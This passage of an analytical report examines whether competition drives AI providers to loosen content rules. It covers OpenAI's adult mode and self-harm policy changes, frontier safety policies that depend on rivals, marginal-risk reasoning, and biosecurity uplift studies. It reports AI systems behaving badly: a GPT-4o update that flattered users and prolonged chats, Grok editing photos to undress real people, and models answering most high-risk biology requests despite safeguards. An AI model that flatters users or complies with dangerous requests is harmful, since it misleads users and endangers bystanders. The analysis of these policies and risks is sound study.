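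This connects the loosening to what customers wanted, but it is weak evidence of competition, since a company can listen to its users without fearing that they will leave. The timing is more informative, because OpenAI was considering erotica months before xAI released Ani and so can't have taken the idea from that product.

### What families allege in court

Lawyers for bereaved families are much more critical of the same rule changes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August and widened their case in October. Their claims are one side's allegations. OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics but said that it continually refines its systems to protect users better, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

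*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this requirement with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" and a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers say a February 2025 revision then reduced the ban to an instruction to take care in risky situations.

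The second allegation is overstated. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the 2025 revision left self-harm off a new list of forbidden content, but that another part of the document still banned encouraging or enabling it.

OpenAI did make the first change, but the text of a rule doesn't show why a company adopted it. A person in crisis may be worse off if a chatbot flatly refuses than if it keeps talking and steers them towards help, and OpenAI could have dropped the refusal for that reason. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Ostrovsky that the company made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". His claim would need evidence of that motive from inside the company to pass the first test.

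The families also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch. The Raines' original complaint claims that Sam Altman moved the date forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) similarly claims, on behalf of a second family, that Altman feared falling behind, overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to one week. If true, this is strong evidence about the race to release models sooner rather than about permissiveness, although a less-tested model may well be more permissive by accident.

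### Flattery, and a safer model that users liked less

The best evidence of how user numbers affect OpenAI's decisions concerns flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, and reconstructed how the company chose an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

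Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. They preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday. By Sunday, after loud complaints about the flattery, the company had decided to withdraw it.

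The episode is only indirectly about permissiveness, because flattering users is different from fulfilling more of their requests. But it shows that managers prioritized the rate at which users return over a warning from their own staff. It also shows how quickly users can punish a company for the result, although a short trial had given no hint that they would.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in August with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and complained that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

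In the middle of the same month, Altman announced the plan for erotica, which became known as adult mode, and said ChatGPT could be friendlier again. He gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Critics quoted in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* (Becher, 2025) called the plan a cheap play for engagement.

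Turley's message is the closest a provider has come, on the public record, to stating the competitive-pressure claim in its own words. In the month when the company promised to loosen, a senior manager complained that a safer model was failing to attract people. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the message or the memo mentioned erotica, so only the timing links them to adult mode.

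### Why adult mode never arrived

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "Code Red" that month as competition from Google and others intensified, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to much of its enormous user base. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) reports that he wanted more personalisation, speed and reliability, and a chatbot able to "answer a wider range of questions". The last goal might mean fewer refusals, or just a model that knows more.

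OpenAI postponed adult mode, its more permissive product, when competition was most intense. Google had alarmed OpenAI with a better model and wide distribution, and OpenAI mostly tried to compete on the same terms. It pushed adult mode back to early 2026 and then delayed it again. OpenAI said the second delay was because it had higher-priority upgrades to work on, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

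In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which follows a report in the Financial Times, describes several objections:

- Engineers struggled to get reliable explicit text from models that had been trained to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts such as incest, and this was hard to filter out.
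- The company's outside advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot.
- Some employees couldn't see what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The system for guessing users' ages was also wrong about one time in ten, counting both adults mistaken for children and children mistaken for adults. The first mistake is a nuisance that an identity check can fix, but the second could have ruined the product.

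The investors objected because they thought the gain was too small for the risk, so premise 7 failed in practice. The Next Web points out that OpenAI was trying to win business customers, who pay well and care about the brand, and that it already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

xAI's loosening of Grok influenced the decision by making it look riskier for OpenAI to loosen too, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Axios reported that xAI's scandal had "spooked" OpenAI's investors.

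### Stricter rules in 2026

In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica had not changed.

OpenAI had meanwhile disappointed another group of loyal users in February by retiring GPT-4o, an agreeable model that fans had once persuaded it to keep. They protested again, but only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model every day (Fortune, 2026), so the company risked little. The episode suggests that a provider will accept angering users if there are few enough of them.

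OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers in August 2026, when it began placing anyone it believed to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse, so stricter written rules are only partial evidence that a product has become stricter.

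On 30 October OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported that ChatGPT would no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even in answer to questions that look harmless. It would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out.

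The second rule covers details that, as OpenAI acknowledged, anyone can find elsewhere online. Refusing to provide them therefore doesn't limit what people can obtain, and it could drive some users away. OpenAI apparently cared more about what its own product contributes to an attack, or about how that would look afterwards. But few people would leave ChatGPT over such a rule, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if many customers objected.

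### Whether rivals followed

On sexual content, the large companies mostly didn't follow xAI. OpenAI announced a looser policy after Ani appeared but never introduced it, and Microsoft had ruled out erotica from the start. This fits Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt's prediction that companies with less reputation to lose will supply looser products.

Realistic images of real people may be an exception. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Washington Post that most companies once avoided them but that these guardrails were coming down because companies were trying to show that "their user bases are really growing". If he is right about the whole industry, this is what the claim predicts. But David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the same reporters that Grok was unlike any other image service, so other companies can't have followed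 very far.

In the tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all became more permissive on political speech. This is consistent with strict providers following xAI, which accepted everything, but it doesn't pass the second test because several other things can also explain the change.

### Other reasons to loosen

One is politics. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme and promised looser speech rules, citing a "cultural tipping point". Axios expected the same mood to affect AI companies. OpenAI released its new Model Spec five weeks after Zuckerberg's announcement, and ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies* links it to the new administration, though without evidence from inside the company.

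Politics explains at least as well as competition does why several companies would relax the same rules at about the same time. It explains the change on erotica less well, because users had requested erotica in 2024 and Zuckerberg's complaints were not about it. The election and many rival product launches both fell between Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' two tests, so their data can't separate the two causes.

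Another explanation is that companies were correcting mistakes. If so, we would expect them to stop refusing harmless requests but keep refusing dangerous ones. The political results fit this well, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI still refused nearly every request about violence against the authorities in the Oversight Board's tests. But correcting mistakes can't explain why Grok edited photographs to undress the people in them.

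A company might correct a mistake in order to compete for users, for example by fixing needless refusals because customers hate them. The claim that competitive pressure leads companies to loosen restrictions would then be true but not very worrying. Loosening is worrying only if it allows requests that harm people, and Grok's image tools are the clearest example among the changes discussed here.

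OpenAI's stated reason is a belief in users' freedom, and some of its staff were making that argument years earlier. In 2020 and 2021, staff disagreed about Replika, a companion app then built on OpenAI's technology, where erotic conversations were common. Some said that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. They lost, and OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. The company adopted their view in October 2025, when it badly needed more daily users, and abandoned it five months later, when investors said that erotica wasn't worth the risk.

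If the belief was there all along, it can't by itself explain why the policy changed when it did. Commercial pressure better explains the timing of both the promise and the retreat. Altman would reply that the technology had also changed, because in 2025 OpenAI could estimate a user's age and detect distress in ways it couldn't in 2021. But the age checks turned out not to be good enough, and OpenAI announced the product before fixing them.

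## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Companies rarely admit to loosening a rule because a competitor had a looser one, but some AI providers have announced in advance that they might loosen their rules on the most dangerous capabilities for this reason. The announcements appear in their frontier safety policies, which are voluntary documents about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. These policies do not cover erotica or political satire.

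### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

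In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on what it might do if another frontier developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards for that capability, but only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
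- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI said the third condition was meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but critics thought it would start one. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, as saying OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Marcus is right that the promise is conditional, but OpenAI can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, with or without the clause. The clause at least commits the company to announcing what it does.

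The framework was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model, though the company had said in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Its conditions require the company to announce any use, and there is no sign of an announcement.

That summer, however, OpenAI slowed some of its own development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026),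 OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

### Anthropic's significant lead

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that approach with one that promises less. GovAI, a research institute, describes how the policy changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

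Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

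The version in force since July 2026 keeps three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
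| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second and third commitments push Anthropic towards the standards of stricter rivals, which OpenAI's clause never does. But the second applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless competitor is enough to void it. The table also lists no duty to delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the case the company says it is preparing for. It would "strongly consider" pausing anyway, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

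The revision mostly affects how fast Anthropic builds new models, and has much less effect on what its models refuse. Anthropic expects to maintain its protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do, and it promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now. The change is therefore more relevant to the capability race than to competition on permissiveness.

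Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He also argued that the companies can't use the collective action problem as an excuse, because they created the race by failing to push for laws that would make their voluntary commitments binding on everyone.

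Others disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In the comments on a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed out that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed "escape clauses". Another replied that the promise in the essay was to delay "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The second reader's interpretation fits the plain meaning of the words better. A company that means to stop only if its rivals stop should say so, as Anthropic now does.

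The weaker commitment has not yet led to obviously weaker conduct. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy may have required the pause, if Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, or the company may have paused voluntarily, in which case it can also choose to end the pause.

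Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 has a similar clause. It describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because it doesn't require Google to announce a change or stay stricter than the rival.

### Marginal risk

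All these policies rely on marginal risk, and the size of that risk depends heavily on what counts as already available elsewhere.

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt some kind of attack, and that 20 would succeed with search engines alone, 50 with a careless rival's model, and 60 with a better model that a careful company is thinking of releasing without safeguards. The careful company's model adds 40 successful attacks compared with search engines, but only 10 compared with the rival's model. The smaller figure measures what this release would change today, and the larger one measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world.

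Marginal risk can mislead when several companies use it. If two companies offer equally good models and 50 attackers would succeed with either, each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because attackers would use the other model if its own were unavailable. If both companies withdrew their models, there would be 30 fewer successful attacks.

One way to prevent this is to compare models with what was available at a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's new release then can't make a dangerous model look harmless. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was riskier because it treated a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that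 rule, a Meta model would not count as a critical risk if another company's model already enabled the same catastrophe.

OpenAI also considers rivals at a later step, when its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group must weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. At this step, OpenAI has no duty to tell the public that a rival's carelessness affected the decision. A careless competitor could therefore influence OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI ever invoking its clause, and outsiders would find this much harder to detect.

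### Four providers and an entrant

Imagine four providers, A to D, with strictness of 9, 8, 6 and 3 in some category. Each follows a simple rule: it may move to its own present level or to one step above its loosest rival, whichever is lower. If sᵢ is the present strictness of provider i, its new level is

sᵢ′ = min(sᵢ, 1 + the lowest sⱼ among its rivals)

Suppose that each provider loosens as far as the rule allows.

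| | A | B | C | D | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | |
| After applying the rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | |
| After an entrant arrives at 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After the entrant closes down | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

Providers A, B and C drop to 4 because D is at 3. D stays at 3 because every rival is stricter. When the entrant arrives at 1, all four drop to 2.

The first drop leaves the effective limit for determined users at 3, because they could already go to D. But if the four providers have equal numbers of users, the average strictness falls from 6.5 to 3.75. This loosening affects the people who stay with their own provider, who were the only ones the stricter rules still restrained.

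A provider's new level is the lower of its present level and the level its loosest rival permits, so it can never rise. After the entrant closes, each provider's loosest rival is at 2, which would permit a level of 3, but every provider stays at 2 because that is its present level. A small company that lasts a few months can therefore loosen the whole market permanently.

A rule that used the level each provider first chose, instead of its present level, would undo some of this. The four would return to 4, 4, 4 and 3 after the entrant left. OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct but doesn't require it to restore them when the rival improves or disappears.

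Under this rule, careful companies can't cause each other to loosen their safeguards unless one first loosens for another reason. Two providers at 6 both stay at 6, because one step above the other would be 7. But this holds only if they measure each other correctly. Suppose each believes the other is two steps looser than it really is. Each sees a rival at 4 and moves to 5, then sees a rival at 3 and moves to 4, and both keep loosening in this way. This kind of error is plausible because companies know their own safeguards much better than their competitors'.

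OpenAI's requirement to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously is a defence against it. Its other conditions could also change the outcome in the table:

- If D's model isn't capable enough to reach the High threshold, D doesn't count as a rival. The loosest rival of A and B is then C, so they drop only to 7, and the levels become 7, 7, 6 and 3. If D's model reaches the threshold but the entrant's doesn't, the levels stop at 4, 4, 4 and 3.
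- If A's model is better than D's, loosening it would give dangerous users something new. That would probably increase the overall risk, so A would have to stay at 9.
- If A has to announce that it is lowering its protection against biological weapons, it may decide that the headlines aren't worth it.

The example already includes the requirement to remain more protective than the rival, as the one step that separates A, B and C from D. That requirement alone constrains a company little, because being stricter than a very careless rival is easy. The condition on overall risk is the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

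### "If we refuse, someone else will do it"

Behind these clauses is an old argument. Applied to an AI provider, it runs:

- Premise 1: If we refuse, another provider will supply the same help.
- Premise 2: So our refusal won't change what happens to anyone.
- Premise 3: An act that doesn't change what happens to anyone isn't wrong.
- Conclusion: It isn't wrong for us to supply the help.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He distinguished it from a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To show the flaw in that excuse, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit steals one bowl of beans, and plainly harms somebody. So the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss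 of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should hold each person responsible for a share of the total harm, even if that share is too small to notice.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk could let several small increases add up to a meaningful one. Suppose that three companies adopt the same condition and treat any increase below 5 percent as not meaningful. If each loosens its rules in turn and raises the total risk by 4 percent, all three meet the condition, but the total risk rises by about 12 percent.

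Assigning each bandit a share of the harm doesn't answer the argument about replacement. If one bandit leaves the beans alone and another takes his portion, the villagers are no better fed. The argument works for AI only if the replacement is immediate, equally good and certain.

A rival often takes time to supply the help that a company refuses to give. If the company is five months ahead of its nearest rival and the help would injure ten people a month, refusing spares 50 people even if the rival eventually supplies the same thing. Defenders can also use those months to repair software or prepare treatments. The argument that refusing achieves nothing because a rival will help anyway is therefore weak for the company in front and much stronger for one whose rival has already released the product. Anthropic's rule about a significant lead follows this logic closely.

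A replacement may also be worse. In the example of the 1,000 attackers, refusing to release the better model without safeguards prevents ten successful attacks. The difference would be close to nothing for a lewd story, but it could be far greater than in that example for hard technical tasks, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the ten highest-ranked models in Epoch AI's database.

Another company may not step in. "Someone else will" usually means "someone else probably will", and the difference matters when the risk is catastrophic. If a refusal has a 5 percent chance of preventing an attack that would kill 1,000 people, it saves 50 lives on average. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Two companies may each supply something only because they expect the other to, even though both might have been willing to refuse.

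Refusing can also influence what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, admits that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but says a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice soon afterward.

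Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but his competitor's documents partly support it. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These practices were easy to copy. It is less clear that companies will copy a refusal that costs them revenue. A company that loosens its safeguards can also set an example, making it easier for the next one to say that everybody does it.

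Most people reject premise 3 even in the remaining case, where a refusal changes nothing. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by proving that another killer was available for the same fee. Glover discussed a principle taken from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover was suspicious of the principle because someone who refuses to be involved may care more about staying blameless than about the victims.

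The suspicion is fair when refusing to take part makes things worse for other people, but it has little force when the outcome is the same either way, since nobody else is harmed by the refusal. Anthropic's reasoning therefore needs more support than the ordinary excuse. Anthropic claims that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because careless developers would take over the frontier, and not merely that pausing would make no difference. If true, this is a serious reason to continue. But it is a prediction about what rivals would do and how much good Anthropic would do by staying at the frontier, and a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge it.

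### The Pentagon episode

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI stepped in within hours. The department had cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could deter businesses that sell to the military from working with Anthropic.

How well this fits the "someone else will do it" prediction depends on whether OpenAI's terms allow the two specific uses that Anthropic had ruled out. OpenAI professed similar concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, as Axios reported. If the critics are right, the department could get from OpenAI at least part of what Anthropic wouldn't provide. If OpenAI's limits hold in practice, the department changed suppliers but still faces the restrictions, and the more permissive provider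 did not set the limit on those two uses.

Anthropic lost business with a very large customer because it refused, and the government's label made the punishment public. A strict provider is seldom punished so visibly for refusing a request, so on this point the episode supports the competitive-pressure claim. But Anthropic did not give way when it lost the business, and consumers took its app to the top of Apple's download chart.

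Publicity and Claude's coding skills may explain much of that interest, though the gain seems to have lasted at least until April, according to Apptopia's figures. Presumably few of the new users wanted a chatbot for autonomous weapons, so they could learn something about the company from its refusal and approve of it without giving anything up. A provider can therefore attract users by refusing someone else's request, which is easier than keeping users whose own requests it refuses.

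Anthropic revised its safety policy during the same dispute. Within a few weeks, it dropped a promise to pause because its rivals might not pause, and it turned down a powerful customer that a rival was ready to accept. The difference makes some sense because Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier during a long pause, whereas the refusal lost it one customer and helped it win others.

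## Which behaviours the problem is serious for

When one company refuses something and a rival supplies it, how much that matters depends on what the thing is. A second source of advice on nerve agents is dangerous, while a second source of rude limericks about a king mostly inconveniences the king. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Can one success do great harm, or does harm add up over many users?
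- Do users seek the behaviour, or do they merely receive it by default?
- Does the harm fall on the user or on bystanders?
- Does the model add anything to what is freely available?

The first two questions identify which provider to focus on. If a single success could be a disaster and the people who want the behaviour will search for a provider that allows it, the most permissive provider matters most. If small harms add up over millions of people who never chose the behaviour, the average across providers matters, and the largest provider influences it most. The other two questions affect how much to worry. Adults can accept a risk to themselves but not on a stranger's behalf, and a model that offers no more than a web search adds little risk.

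### Small harms to many people, and one large harm

In a hypothetical market of 100 million users, 95 percent use a strict provider and 5 percent use a loose one. Each year, 1 in 100,000 users of the strict provider and 20 in 100,000 users of the loose one come to harm through a model's behaviour, for example by acting on bad medical advice.

| | Strict provider | Loose provider | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
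| Start (rates of 1 and 20) | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| The loose provider doubles its rate to 40 | 950 | 2,000 | 2,950 |
| The strict provider moves to 5 instead | 4,750 | 1,000 | 5,750 |

A small change in the strict provider's default outweighs a large one at the loose provider, because the strict provider has 19 times as many users. This is true even though a user of the loose provider runs 20 times the risk. If the strict provider went from 1 harm per 100,000 to 5, the loose provider would have to go from 20 to 96 to do as much extra damage.

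Suppose the strict provider, now at 5, considers returning to 1 but fears that users will leave for its rival. Every million who leave add 190 harms. The return would still reduce the total unless more than 20 million left, about a fifth of its users. Even Pornhub, which shut people out completely, lost only about a fifth of the affected hours to rivals. (The people who leave may be the ones most at risk, in which case the provider could afford to lose fewer.)

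Now suppose ten people want help with a weapon and will try every provider. If they behaved like everyone else, nine or ten of them would use the strict provider. Because they search, all ten reach the loose one, so its small market share offers no protection. The strict provider could halve or double its refusals without changing what these ten can get.

The table applies the four questions to six cases.

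| Behaviour | How harm arises | Sought or received | Who bears the harm | What the model adds | Is the weakest link serious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass harm | One success is enough | Sought | Bystanders | Uncertain, probably growing | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| Sexual images of real people | Adds up, but each image can do serious harm | Sought, often on impulse | Bystanders | Ease and an audience | Yes, especially if the permissive provider is popular |
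| Erotica for adults | Adds up, if there is any | Sought | The user | Interaction | No |
| Conversations with minors or people in crisis | Adds up, but one case can be a death | Both | The user | A listener who is always there | For minors, yes; in a crisis, large providers' defaults matter more |
| Flattery and political slant | Adds up | Mostly received | The user and the public | Personal answers on a huge scale | No, large providers' defaults matter more |
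| Criticism of governments | Rarely | Sought | Usually nobody | Saved effort | No, a permissive provider is a benefit |

### Help with weapons of mass harm

Someone who wants a permissive model for biology has many options. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on 398 high-risk requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the requests as ones a model should refuse from general users. Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent, Beam 65 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61 percent. The other ten each refused at most 36 percent. An answer counted as compliance even if it was wrong or incomplete, so these figures measure how willing the models were to answer, not how useful their answers were.

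One of those ten was Kimi K2.6, which refused about 95 percent of the main prompts in *RefusalBench*. The two tests used different prompts, and a model's apparent strictness in biology evidently depends heavily on how researchers test it.

All 13 models, including the strictest, answered at least 97 percent of a separate set of harmless biology prompts, so a student would gain little from a more permissive one. A working scientist may gain more, since 149 of the high-risk requests concerned legitimate research that somebody could exploit.

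All 13 models also outscored the median expert on questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. They scored between 48 and 61 percent, and 31 percent would have been enough. But doing well on a written test is different from getting a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the latter directly. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a permissive provider would add.

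It found no significant benefit. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Only nine people finished in all, so the results are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6 or cutting it by three-quarters. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate was also uncertain, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

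Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat logs and found that bad AI advice contributed to the trial's result, which sceptics had taken as evidence that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Of the 60 people with AI who had asked for materials at one stage, 27 went on to use the wrong ones and four more chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much a current model would help novices.

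Even the 2025 models helped a lot on tasks that people do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Participants could use several models at once, and 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the safeguards, so most of them did not need an especially permissive provider.

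Reflection AI ran a smaller trial of its own before releasing Beam. It gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

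That conclusion is too strong. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether either model improves on a search engine. The participant who scored 56 also matters more than an average reflects, because most people failing is little reassurance when one success could be a disaster.

Even a modest improvement could matter a lot. Suppose ten determined people each have a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack that would injure 100,000 people, and a permissive model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The expected number of injuries rises from 10,000 to 14,000. That increase is more harm than the strict provider added in the earlier example by loosening its default for 95 million people. The starting figures are invented, and the real chance may be far smaller, but the calculation shows why a permissive provider with few users can still be important.

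People do ask for this kind of help. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone applying for scientific funding is probably a trained researcher, who could write the proposal without AI or take it to another chatbot. Anthropic sensibly urged its competitors to look for similar abuse, because its block covers only its own models.

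According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", but only in comparison with similar open-weight models. By that standard, a new model looks harmless because permissive models are already on the market.

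### Sexual images, real and imaginary

A person who appears in a fake nude never agreed to it and can't avoid it by choosing a strict chatbot. The risk depends on which services other people use. If 5 percent of the population use a permissive image generator, about ten of a typical person's 200 acquaintances do.

The large number of Grok images suggested that many people will create such images only if a popular app makes it easy. The permissive provider's size therefore matters here in a way it doesn't for weapons.

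Partial restrictions also leave a good deal of harm in place. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok until late January for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). After xAI restricted the editing of real people's photographs, the testers still found it fairly easy to get revealing images, even with a free account.

Erotica about imaginary people is different in almost every way. The reader is an adult who asked for it, no third party is involved, and plenty of it was available long before chatbots existed. A model adds a partner who replies. Common Sense Media reports that Grok's companions reward users who return every day by unlocking clothing for the characters, and send notifications inviting them to resume a sexual scenario. It warns that these features create dependency.

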